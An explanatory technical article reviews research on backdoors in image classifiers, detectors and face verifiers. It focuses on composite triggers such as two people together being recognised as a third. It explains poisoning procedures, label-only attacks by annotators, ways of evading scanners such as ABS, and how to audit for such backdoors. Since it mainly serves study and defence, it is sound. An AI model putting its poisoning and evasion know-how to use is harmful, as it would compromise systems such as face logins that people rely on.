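# Backdoor triggers made from combinations of ordinary objects in images

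## How backdoors in image models work

A backdoor in an image model is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. On all other images the model works as its owner expects. Early research dealt mostly with triggers such as a small sticker or a pattern of pixels, but a combination of things the model already recognises can also be a trigger. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a face recogniser that correctly names person A or person B when either is alone in a photograph, but reports person C, who is absent, when A and B appear together. The trigger is the presence of both people, so other photographs of them also work. If such a model controlled a login, A and B could stand in front of the camera together and get in as C.

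Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because a test set of single portraits never shows A and B together. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes backdoors as dormant in normal testing. It adds that developers rely heavily on public datasets and third-party models, which no single organisation can fully vet.

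### What an image model outputs

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The pixels go in at one end, and each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. At the other end comes one raw score for each label the model knows. This score is the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_M$ of the $M$ labels into probabilities:

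$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the model reports the label with the highest one.

Suppose a photograph of A and B together gives a logit of 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 0 for C, and ignore all other labels. The softmax gives A about 62%, B about 38% and C well under 1%, so the model reports A, which doesn't show that B scored almost as high. Lin and colleagues start from the observation that when an image contains features of several labels, all of those labels get large logits, even though the model reports only one. An untampered model therefore already has the information that A and B are both present. The backdoor has to link that pair of signals to the logit of C.

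The face recogniser is a single-label classifier, which chooses one answer per image, while a multi-label classifier reports every category it finds. *Clean-image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) writes the multi-label answer as a list of zeros and ones, $y = [l_1, l_2, \dots, l_K]$, where $l_i = 1$ means that category $i$ is in the image. For MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the list has 80 entries, and no image contains more than 18 of the categories. A common design puts each logit through its own function, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, and reports the category if the result passes a threshold. Because each category has its own threshold test, "traffic light" can drop out of the answer while "person" and "car" stay in. A backdoor in such a model can make a category disappear, make one appear, or exchange one for another. However, newer multi-label models also learn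 which labels tend to occur together, and Chen and colleagues rely on those correlations to let one group of labels affect another.

Object detectors also locate objects, marking each with a labeled rectangle called a bounding box. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, one network extracts features from the whole image, a second proposes regions that might hold an object, and a third labels or rejects each region. Lin and colleagues treat each box's label as independent of the others, and conclude that placing trigger objects in a scene cannot change the detector's output for an unrelated object elsewhere in it. Their backdoor therefore causes a false detection where the trigger objects are, such as a traffic light where a person holds an umbrella overhead.

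### Planting a backdoor with a patch

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels on the training images. If some of those labels are wrong in a consistent pattern, the model can learn that pattern too. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which causes errors when the trigger is present. It can also make the model less accurate overall or cause errors on a few test images chosen in advance.

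The classic demonstration comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took a random part of the training images, made copies with a small patch stamped on them, changed the labels of the copies, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The false label that the patch is meant to produce is the target label. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, treat this kind of training as a search for the weights $\theta$ that make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

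$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta)$$

The first term sums the loss over the clean images with their true labels, and the second sums it over the stamped images with the target label. A network with enough capacity can fit both, because the patch distinguishes the stamped images from the clean ones.

Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with the false digit the network was trained to give when the trigger was present. The backdoor raised the error rate on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the trigger, the network failed to give the false digit at most 0.09% of the time.

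They then backdoored a Faster R-CNN detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger used, the detector labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

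The backdoored detectors had an average accuracy of 87.1% to 90.2% on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average would have seen little wrong. But the version with the bomb trigger was only 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, the class that the attack makes it assign to stop signs, while the detector without a backdoor was 88.3% accurate. Checking the accuracy of each class would have given the buyer a reason to investigate.

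Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, which holds the most developed image features. Lin and colleagues see this as the main weakness of patch triggers, because the patch becomes an exceptionally strong feature of the target label, and tools that reconstruct triggers from a finished model look for such features. A trigger made of familiar faces or objects does not have to introduce such a feature.

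### How researchers measure a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images containing the full trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Both are high when a backdoor succeeds, and papers usually report them together.

The attack success rate (ASR) is informative only when compared with a control, because clean models also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues ran clean multi-label models on images containing their trigger, and the models gave the attacker's intended answer on 9.4% to 36.6% of them because they missed an object. To exclude these errors, they scored the backdoored models only on images that the clean models had got right.

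A high ASR also doesn't show that the model needs the whole combination. If the face recogniser output C whenever A appeared alone, its ASR could still be 100%. Clean accuracy would barely reveal the fault either. The recogniser in Lin and colleagues' experiment distinguishes 1,283 people, so if the test images were spread evenly among them, getting one person wrong every time would lower clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

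The usual measure for multi-label classifiers and detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that it finds. Lowering the threshold for reporting a category tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one category as a score from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean over all categories; many papers multiply it by 100. A detector must also put its boxes in the right place, which is measured by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, this ratio had to reach 0.5 for a detection to count.

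Lin and colleagues report mean average precision (mAP) instead of attack success rate (ASR) for their detectors, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that the backdoor worked on 72% of images. Their headline average "attack success rate" of 76.5% is the mean of three mAP scores and four true percentages, one of them from a text classifier.

A mean over many categories can also hide damage to one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, repeated Chen and colleagues' attack on Pascal VOC 2007, a photograph collection with 20 categories. Overall mean average precision (mAP) was 91.8, but average precision for the category the attack targeted was 74.8.

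### Who is in a position to plant one

Gu et al. and Lin et al. assume that the attacker controls training. A customer either pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads a finished one. In *BadNets*, the customer fixes the architecture, withholds a validation set from the trainer, and accepts the model if its accuracy on that set is high enough. Within those limits, the attacker can do almost anything, including editing images, changing labels, adding samples, altering the training settings, or setting weights by hand. The validation set offers little protection because it contains only clean images.

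A backdoor's effect can also survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs stamped with the trigger. For a network retrained the same way from a model without a backdoor, adding the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

An annotator has much less power. Chen and colleagues consider a labelling contractor who can give false labels to a small part of the training set but cannot alter the images. The contractor does not know which model the owner will train and cannot influence the training process. This position is realistic. Rong and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, point to companies that collect many images through their own business and outsource the labelling. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning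 is All You Need*, add crowd-sourced annotation and training one model on the outputs of another.

Attacks from this position are called "clean-image" attacks, a term that is easy to confuse with "clean-label", which means nearly the reverse. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct.

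An annotator who cannot edit the images needs a trigger that the photographs already contain, such as an ordinary object. Wenger and colleagues give the example of relabelling every photograph of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", which makes the pencil a trigger. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as an attacker adding a pattern both to training samples and to the images shown to the finished model. That description does not quite cover this case, because a pencil can be on a table whether or not an attacker put it there. Rong and colleagues count this as a weakness of triggers made from object categories, because the attacker depends on scenes that happen to contain the objects and cannot produce the trigger at will from any clean image. Chen and colleagues reply in effect that an attacker can compose an image with the right objects in it. The disagreement hardly matters to the model's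 owner, since a backdoor triggered by accident still gives a wrong answer.

Label-only attacks can also lower accuracy on clean data, because the falsely labelled images are real and the model repeats the false label on similar images in the clean test set. Xu and colleagues found that earlier label-only methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, to reach an ASR above 50%. Their own method reached 92.1% with a loss of 0.6 points, using false labels on 0.5% of the images. It selects a visual feature that has little to do with the classes, and the attacker must use a generative model to insert that feature into each image at test time. An attacker who relies on unedited scenes cannot do this.

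The two positions also differ in what a defender can inspect. An owner who suspects the annotators still has the images and labels, and can have a sample relabelled. However, Chen and colleagues argue that a small number of deliberate errors is hard to tell from ordinary carelessness. Someone who has bought or downloaded a finished model often has only the weights. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason their programme concentrated on inspecting models after training.

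## What makes a trigger composite

A composite trigger consists of two or more features that the model already recognises, and the attacker intends it to work only when all of them are present. Each of those features is a component. In the face recogniser of Lin and colleagues, the components are person A and person B, and the target label is person C. Two components can be present or absent in four ways:

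| A present | B present | Untampered model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | ordinary answer | ordinary answer |
| yes | no | A | A |
| no | yes | B | B |
| yes | yes | A or B | C |

The rows with one component matter as much as the last row, because they rule out a backdoor that A or B can trigger alone.

The components of a composite trigger are classes, not particular pictures. Lin and colleagues point out that a backdoor trained on one fixed photograph of person A's face might not react to A in profile, whereas theirs is trained on many pictures of both people in the trigger.

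Lin and colleagues call the planted rule "XOR-like". XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, while AND is true only when both hold. The rule for the target label C is an AND, because C appears only in the last row. XOR does describe the rule for the labels A and B. The backdoored model outputs A or B when exactly one of the two people is present, whereas an untampered model does so when at least one is. An auditor who took "XOR" as the rule for C would test photographs of A alone and miss the backdoor.

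Lin and colleagues also trained face recognisers with three and four trigger people, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only slightly, from 86.3% with two people to 85.0% with three and 83.6% with four. But the table grows quickly with more components. Four people can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and only the one with all four present should produce C. A test set of single portraits covers the combinations with one trigger person or none. Neither clean accuracy nor ASR measures the six pairs and four groups of three.

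### All of the parts or any of them

The term "multi-trigger" usually describes a backdoor with several triggers that each work alone, rather than one with a composite trigger. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten different triggers in models that sort small pictures into ten classes. Each trigger appeared on 1% of the training images, and all ten had the same target label, so the rule for that label was an OR, meaning any one trigger was enough. Averaged over four network designs, every trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 94% when used alone, and the mean was 98.5%.

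In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) describe an attack with several target labels. Each label has its own set of triggers, any one of which is enough to produce that label. They contrast this with an earlier design in which all the triggers must be present together.

To stop an any-of backdoor, a defender must destroy every trigger in the image, as Hou and colleagues note, whereas hiding one component should be enough to stop a composite trigger. But composite triggers are harder to discover. A tester who tries any one of ten independent triggers sees a wrong answer immediately, while a tester who tries components A and B of a composite trigger separately sees two correct answers.

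Some attacks require several artificial patterns. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) hides a faint pattern in each of an image's three channels, the layers of colour data that make it up, and claims that the backdoor works only when all three patterns are present. But each poisoned training image contains just one of the patterns, and all of these images have the target label. This should teach the network to react to each pattern separately, so the need for all three presumably depends on a single pattern being too weak to change the answer. Even if all three are needed, the trigger isn't composite in the sense used here, because the patterns aren't things the model already recognises.

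Putting several patterns into every poisoned image doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will require all of them. *A4O* (2025) combines several kinds of trigger in this way and treats the result as a complex version of a single trigger. Li and colleagues blended four patterns into each poisoned image and also tested patterns separately. The four together had an attack success rate of at least 90%, but a photographic filter alone still produced the target label on 52.86% of images, and a slight warping of the image alone did so on 21.37%.

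This is unsurprising given the training data. Every poisoned image contained all four patterns, and no image showed the filter alone with a correct label, so nothing in the data taught the network to treat the filter alone as harmless. A composite trigger made from known classes has an advantage because the ordinary training set already contains many photographs of A labelled A and of B labelled B, which teach the network the two middle rows of the table. The set may contain no photographs of A beside a person other than B, so the network may have fewer relevant examples for that case.

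### Triggers that work on one class

A source-specific backdoor reacts to a trigger only in images of certain classes, called source classes. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a recogniser that mistakes person A, the source class, for person D when A wears sunglasses, but still recognises person B in the same sunglasses. The more common kind is source-agnostic, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) defines as a backdoor whose trigger works on inputs of any class. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) traces the source-specific idea to the 2019 paper on Neural Cleanse, a tool that reconstructs triggers. The tool searches for a trigger that works on arbitrary inputs, so it has more trouble finding a backdoor limited to a few classes.

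An attacker creates the restriction with cover samples, which contain the trigger but belong to other classes and keep their correct labels. In an experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), 2% of the training images were source-class images with the trigger and a false label, and another 0.1% were cover samples. The resulting model gave the target label to 97% of source-class images with the trigger. It also gave that label to 12.1% of images from other classes with the trigger, so the restriction was strong but incomplete. In experiments with OmClic, adding more cover samples made the trigger work less often on other classes but also weakened the attack on the source class.

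This rule is also an AND, since it requires both person A and sunglasses. It differs from a composite trigger because the face recogniser has no label for sunglasses, so there is no correct answer for sunglasses alone that the attacker has to preserve. In a composite trigger, both parts have their own labels, and the model must keep recognising each.

A source-specific backdoor can’t be distinguished from a composite trigger by varying only the source and the added object when the added object is itself a class. Suppose the source image shows person A, and the trigger is person B standing next to A. Both kinds of backdoor output class C only when A and B appear together. An image of a third person, K, with A and B in the background would distinguish them. A source-specific backdoor should not change the prediction, because K is not the source class, while a composite trigger may still produce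 C.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, handle the overlap by separating the type of trigger from the type of backdoor. The trigger type is what the attacker adds to an image, and the backdoor type determines which images get the wrong label. They count "composite" as a trigger type and "source-specific" as a backdoor type, so one backdoor could be both. For example, A and B together might cause pictures of K to be labelled C but have no effect on pictures of anyone else. This distinction is useful but fits awkwardly when A and B are the whole picture, because there is no other subject to mislabel.

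### A single ordinary object

A single everyday object can work as a trigger, but such a trigger is not composite. Wenger and colleagues mention earlier work in which sunglasses and bandanas were effective triggers, and they give the example of a plant that makes a model misclassify the coffee cup beside it.

If the trigger were a single object A that the model must also recognize, photographs of A would need both the correct label A and the attacker's false label C. Lin and colleagues argue that this conflict would substantially lower the model's accuracy on A, and say it is why patch triggers usually have nothing to do with the model's task. A combination avoids the conflict because A alone can keep its correct label while A together with a second object gets label C.

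Wenger and colleagues' *Natural Backdoor Datasets* searches photograph collections for objects that appear together, but it uses a single object as the trigger, so the trigger is not composite. The method builds a network that links two kinds of object if they appear in the same photographs, and weights each link by the number of photographs they share. It picks an object with many strong links as the trigger, then selects objects linked to it that rarely appear with one another. Without that last step, the model might associate the target label with the wrong objects.

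One trigger this method finds in Open Images, a large public collection, is jeans, which can affect classes including guitar, motorcycle, umbrella and horse. An attacker or researcher then relabels the photographs of those things that also contain jeans. Across three triggers from Open Images, the backdoored models classified 72% of clean images correctly, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor, and gave the target label for 68% of images with the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues left out the step that separates the neighbours, the backdoored models classified 58% of clean images correctly and gave the target label for 63% of images with the trigger.

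A co-occurrence trigger is a composite trigger whose components appear together naturally in unedited images, and the model should react only to the combination. Photographs of objects that appear together can also be used to train a model to react to just one of them. If jeans are the trigger, for example, the model should react to them whether they appear next to a guitar or a horse.

Wenger and colleagues rejected "man", "woman" and "human hand" as triggers because people appear in photographs so often that they could activate the backdoor by accident. A composite trigger can use such common objects, as Lin and colleagues did with a person and an umbrella, because two common objects can still form an uncommon pair, especially if the attacker also requires a particular arrangement.

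### With and without another subject

Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a composite trigger. In "trigger-only" mode, the image shows A and B, and the model classifies it as C. In "trigger+other" mode, A and B appear in a picture of K, and the model labels the picture C instead of K. Patch attacks normally use "trigger+other" mode, because a patch without a picture around it is not a meaningful input. But a photograph of two people is an ordinary input for a face recogniser, so a composite trigger can be the entire subject.

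For the tests with K, Lin and colleagues placed the faces of A and B in the background, scaled them to fit and left K's face uncovered. The attack success rate was 81.7%, compared with 86.3% for the trigger alone. A text classifier whose trigger combined two news topics showed a similar drop, from 89.2% to 84.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the original subject's features, which weaken the trigger's effect. They didn't try this mode on their two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, which have too little room for a third subject, or on object detectors, which label each object separately.

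Adding K also adds cases to the truth table. K alone should give K, and K with only one of the components should give an ordinary answer. A single-label classifier may reasonably output either person's label when two are in view, so the useful check in these cases is whether it outputs C, not which of the two labels it gives.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some composite triggers work only when their components are in a certain arrangement. One of Lin and colleagues' detectors falsely detects a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead, but it correctly labels a photograph of people with an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead. The trigger is still composite, but it requires a particular spatial relation as well as both objects. A complete test therefore needs both images with one object missing and images with the two objects in the wrong arrangement.

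A harder case is a target that is also a component, so that A and B together give A. In a single-label classifier, this rule would be almost impossible to distinguish from normal behavior. An untampered model already outputs A whenever A's logit is higher than B's, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) would be high even without a backdoor. The planted rule would change the output only on images where the model would otherwise have chosen B. The last row of the table is therefore distinctive for a single-label classifier only if the target is a class other than A or B.

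Multi-label classifiers differ from single-label ones because the correct output for an image containing objects A and B lists both. A backdoor that removes A from the list whenever B is present clearly changes that output, while an image with A alone is still labelled A. The backdoor therefore requires both objects, even though its target is one of them.

Ma and colleagues' attack depends on a combination, as a composite trigger does, but the combination isn't made of ordinary objects. Their trigger works only if the image also has some everyday property that the model doesn't classify, such as a smile in a portrait or rain in a traffic scene. In one experiment, the trigger was a white square and the property was simulated rain. A traffic-sign classifier gave the target label to 98.9% of rainy images with the square, 2.5% of rainy images without it, and 1.1% of images with the square but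 no rain.

Those figures are close to a strict AND, and they depended on counterexamples. Half of the poisoned images were cover samples, which had the square but no rain and kept the correct label. When poisoned images made up 1% of the training set instead of 12%, the ASR fell to 72.4%, and the square without rain produced the target label 21.5% of the time. Although the attack requires both rain and the square, its trigger is not composite, because the white square is a new pattern and neither rain nor a white square is one of the traffic sign classes the model recognizes.

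### Building the rule from existing features

A small scoring model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes it easier to see how known features can produce an AND. Suppose that a face recogniser already measures how strongly the features of A, B and C appear in a photograph. Call these strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, where 0 means absent and 1 means clearly visible. An untampered model could give the three people scores of $10a$, $10b$ and $10c$ and report the person with the highest score. The backdoor changes only the score for C:

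$$
\begin{aligned}
s_A &= 10a \\
s_B &= 10b \\
s_C &= 10c + \max(0,\; 14(a+b) - 12)
\end{aligned}
$$

The added term is zero until $a+b$ passes $12/14$, or about 0.86, and grows from there. For clearly visible faces the scores are:

| Photograph | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 0 | 2 | A |
| B alone | 0 | 10 | 2 | B |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | C |
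| A and B | 10 | 10 | 16 | C |

If these scores are logits, the softmax gives C a probability of about 99.5% when A and B appear together. When A appears alone, it gives A more than 99.9%, so the output shows almost no sign of the backdoor. The values 14 and 12 also set the trade-off between reacting reliably to the pair and ignoring a single component.

The maximum with zero ensures that a photograph of C alone is still classified as C. Without it, C's score for that photograph would be $10 - 12 = -2$, below the scores of 0 for A and B. Many neural networks apply this same function between their layers to replace negative values with zero.

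The model also offers a simple explanation for the lower ASR when K is in the picture. Suppose K scores $10k$, and A and B are small or partly hidden, with strengths of 0.7 each. C then scores $14 \times 1.4 - 12 = 7.6$. If only A and B are present, they score 7 each, so C has the highest score. If K is also clearly visible, it scores 10 and the trigger fails. A weaker trigger lowers the scores of A and B along with C's, but doesn't affect K's.

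The added term sums two measurements that the recogniser already makes and applies a threshold to the sum. A network can therefore build a conjunction from its existing features without learning to detect a new object or pattern.

The evidence from Lin and colleagues mostly supports the idea that real networks do this. In their face recogniser, they trained only the final fully connected layers, which combine the features that earlier layers extract, and still reached an ASR of 86.3%. They also retrained parts of a clean object recogniser so that an airplane and a car together gave "bird". Retraining only the last three layers, all fully connected, produced an ASR of 62.8%. This left the convolutional features unchanged, so the clean model's features already contained enough information for the backdoor to work on most images.

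Retraining the last five layers raised the ASR to 77.0%, and a model trained from scratch reached 80.8%. Changing the earlier features therefore seems to help, even if it isn't necessary. Retraining only the final layer gave 22.5%. That layer can reweight the features it receives but has no thresholding step before the scores, which may partly explain the low ASR.

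## Combining two classes in a single-label classifier

Lin and colleagues introduced the composite trigger and tested it in 2020 on three image classifiers. The first sorts the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The second distinguishes 43 German traffic signs, and the third is the face recogniser with 1,283 people. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and they have 7, 9 and 16 layers with adjustable weights. Such networks were standard at the time, but many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others.

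In the CIFAR-10 model, the trigger is an airplane and a car together, and the target label is "bird".

### Training on joined pictures

A single-label dataset has few or no pictures of two components together. A CIFAR-10 picture, for example, is only 32 pixels wide and shows one object that nearly fills it. Lin and colleagues therefore made the combinations with a mixer, a procedure that joins parts of two images into one. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the mixer joins half of one picture to half of another. It picks the halves at random, so every important part of an object is likely to appear in some of the joined pictures.

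The face photographs are 224 pixels wide and have more background. For these, the mixer cuts the face out of one photograph and pastes it into another so that the two faces don't overlap much. It varies the size and position of the pasted face.

The training set contains three kinds of image:

| Kind | CIFAR-10 example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | a whole frog | frog |
| Mixed sample | halves of two different frog pictures | frog |
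| Poisoned image | half an airplane and half a car | bird |

In symbols, if $x_K$ and $x'_K$ are two images of the same class $K$, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are images of the two components, the joined images and their labels are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mixed sample:} \quad & (\text{mixer}(x_K, x'_K),\; K) \\
\text{poisoned image:} \quad & (\text{mixer}(x_A, x_B),\; C)
\end{aligned}
$$

Lin and colleagues replaced half of the normal images with mixed samples and added a smaller number of poisoned images. The poisoned images made up about 9% of the training data for CIFAR-10, 2% for traffic signs and 0.08% for faces. The figure for faces corresponds to 467 images in each pass through the training data. The mixer makes a new set for every pass, so the network trains on many more in total, and the result does not show that 467 images would be enough.

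The poisoned images contain only the two components. The finished backdoor is also meant to work on photographs of a third person, K, with A and B in the background, but Lin and colleagues chose not to include such photographs in the poisoned data because K's features might confuse the training.

Their training procedure minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{sim}}$$

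$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{sim}}$, which covers only images labelled A, B or C. $L_{\text{sim}}$ is small when the network represents images with the same label by similar lists of numbers and images with different labels by dissimilar ones. Because a joined picture of A and B has the label C, $L_{\text{sim}}$ pushes its representation towards those of ordinary pictures of C and away from those of A alone and B alone. Lin and colleagues added this term to make training more stable. Their experiments don't vary it, so how much it contributes to the result is unknown.

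### The edge between the two halves

Joining two images leaves an edge, a line along which the pixel values change abruptly. If only the poisoned images had this edge, the network could fit all of them by labeling any image with the edge "bird", without learning anything about airplanes and cars together.

Mixed samples are meant to make the edge a poor clue to the label. In a rough count for CIFAR-10, all 5,000 training images with an edge are labelled "bird" if there are no mixed samples. Including 25,000 mixed samples, spread evenly over the ten classes, adds 2,500 edges labelled "bird" and 22,500 with other labels, so only 7,500 of the 30,000 images with an edge, or 25%, are labelled "bird". That is still three times the share of any other label, but the objects in the picture are a much better guide to the label than the edge is. In the face data, the edge is almost useless as a clue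 because only about 0.2% of the joined photographs have the target label.

To test whether the mixed samples matter in practice, Lin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on different selections of the three kinds of image. They then scanned each model for backdoors with Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which raises the activation of individual neurons and checks whether this pushes the output towards one label. From the suspicious neurons, ABS reconstructs a possible trigger, either a pattern of pixels or a filter over the whole image. It then applies this trigger to ordinary images and reports the fraction that change to the suspected label. For typical patch backdoors, this score is often above 0.9.

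| Training images | Clean accuracy | ASR | ABS score, pixel pattern | ABS score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only, no backdoor | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| Normal, mixed and poisoned | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Normal and poisoned | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixed and poisoned | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |

The model trained without mixed samples had by far the highest attack success rate (ASR), 98.4%. But the trigger that ABS reconstructed from it was a straight line where the mixer joins the two halves, and this line alone had a success rate of 1.0. The ASR test could not reveal the problem because the mixer had also made the test images, so they all had the same kind of edge. The 98.4% mostly measured how reliably the network responds to an edge. By clean accuracy and ASR alone, this model would have looked like the best attack of the three.

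Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned the combination at all. This is plausible, but the scan only shows that a line is enough to produce "bird". Testing whether the combination has any effect would require pictures of an airplane and a car without an edge between them. Someone who knows which mixer the attacker used could also check for the shortcut without a scanner, by joining halves of two frog pictures. If the model outputs "bird", it is responding to the edge.

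Leaving out the normal images lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and led ABS to find a filter with a success rate of 1.0, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the joining edges in another form. They explain the loss of accuracy with a plot of 500 normal and 500 mixed images. The mixed images lay closer together and had no outliers, so a network trained on them alone learns too narrow a version of each class.

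Even with mixed samples, the network could learn a shortcut, which is to answer "bird" whenever the two halves of an image come from different classes. Each mixed sample joins two images of one class, and each poisoned image joins A and B, so no training image joins, for example, a frog and a ship to contradict this rule. There is some evidence that the CIFAR-10 network did not learn it. A detection method that Lin and colleagues propose, which joins images from all pairs of classes, singled out airplanes and cars as the classes leading to "bird". They could not complete that analysis for the face recogniser because it took too long, so it is not known whether two people other than A and B could also produce C.

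### Clean accuracy and attack success

With all three kinds of training image, the classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | ASR, trigger only | ASR, trigger+other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | not tested |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |

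Lin and colleagues say that clean models very rarely gave the target label on the same images, so ordinary mistakes explain little of the ASR. Clean accuracy falls only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classifies 30 fewer of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, which could be chance variation between two training runs. If all 30 were in one class, though, accuracy on that class would be 3 points lower.

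The attack success rates depend heavily on the test images. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, 900 for traffic signs and 500 for faces, and made them with the same mixers as the training images. The CIFAR-10 and traffic sign results therefore come from images that join half of one object to half of another, which are quite different from a photograph of two ordinary objects. Some of the failures may be simple recognition errors, since the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one in six whole images.

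The face test is closer to a real scene because both faces are complete. The 81.7% for photographs that also show a third person is particularly informative because the poisoned images never included one. A weakness of the test is that the photographs are frames from YouTube videos. If frames from the same video are in both the training and test sets, the test faces are close copies of faces the network trained on. That could account for part of the 99.7% accuracy and make the ASR higher than it would be with new photographs.

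The mean trigger-only ASR of the three image classifiers is 84.2%. Lin and colleagues' overall average of 76.5% is lower because it includes the mean average precision (mAP) scores of their object detectors. Their average accuracy loss of 0.5% also includes the detectors' loss in mAP, and the average loss for the image classifiers alone is just under 0.3 points.

### More components and more targets

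The attack success rate for faces fell by less than 3 percentage points as the trigger grew from two people to four. Lin and colleagues tested 500 images, so chance alone can move a rate near 85% by about 3 points in either direction. The decline may therefore not be real, although a steep one would have been visible. Clean accuracy was 99.7% for two and three people and 99.6% for four.

A larger combination should be harder to learn in one way that these figures don't measure. If the network works like the small scoring model above, a complete two-person trigger scores twice as high as one person alone, but a complete four-person trigger scores only a third higher than three people. That leaves less room for a threshold that accepts the full group and rejects every incomplete one.

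Lin and colleagues also planted several backdoors in one face recogniser, each with its own combination of people and its own target label. The attack success rate was 85.6% with two targets and 84.4% with three, and clean accuracy was 99.6% in both cases. Finding one composite trigger in a model therefore doesn't rule out others.

### Images made without the mixer

An attacker does not need the mixer after training, because any picture with both components should trigger the backdoor. Lin and colleagues tested this by combining faces by hand in Photoshop. The backdoor worked on 8 of 9 images that showed only A and B, and on 7 of 9 that also showed someone else.

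These images matter because they were made differently from the training images, so a network that relied on some peculiarity of the mixer would probably have failed on them. But there are so few that eight successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%, and seven in nine with a rate from about 45% to 94%. The images were also edited by hand, so they may differ from a photograph of two people standing together, who would share the same light and focus. Lin and colleagues photographed real scenes only for an object detector.

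A larger test used 1,000 images in which the relative size of the two faces varied and one face was placed in each of eight zones around the other. The attack success rate stayed largely the same, which is less surprising given that the mixer had also varied size and position during training.

### Face verification

A face recogniser can only name people on a fixed list. Many real systems instead use face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, even for people who were not in the training data. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the distance between two embeddings is below a threshold, the system accepts the photographs as showing the same person.

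Lin and colleagues trained such a network on triplets of photographs. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive example that should end up close to it, and a negative example that should end up far away. Normally the positive example is another photograph of the same person, and the negative example shows somebody else. To plant the backdoor, they added triplets in which a joined picture of A and B counts as a photograph of C. Training on these triplets moves the joined picture towards C and away from A alone and B alone.

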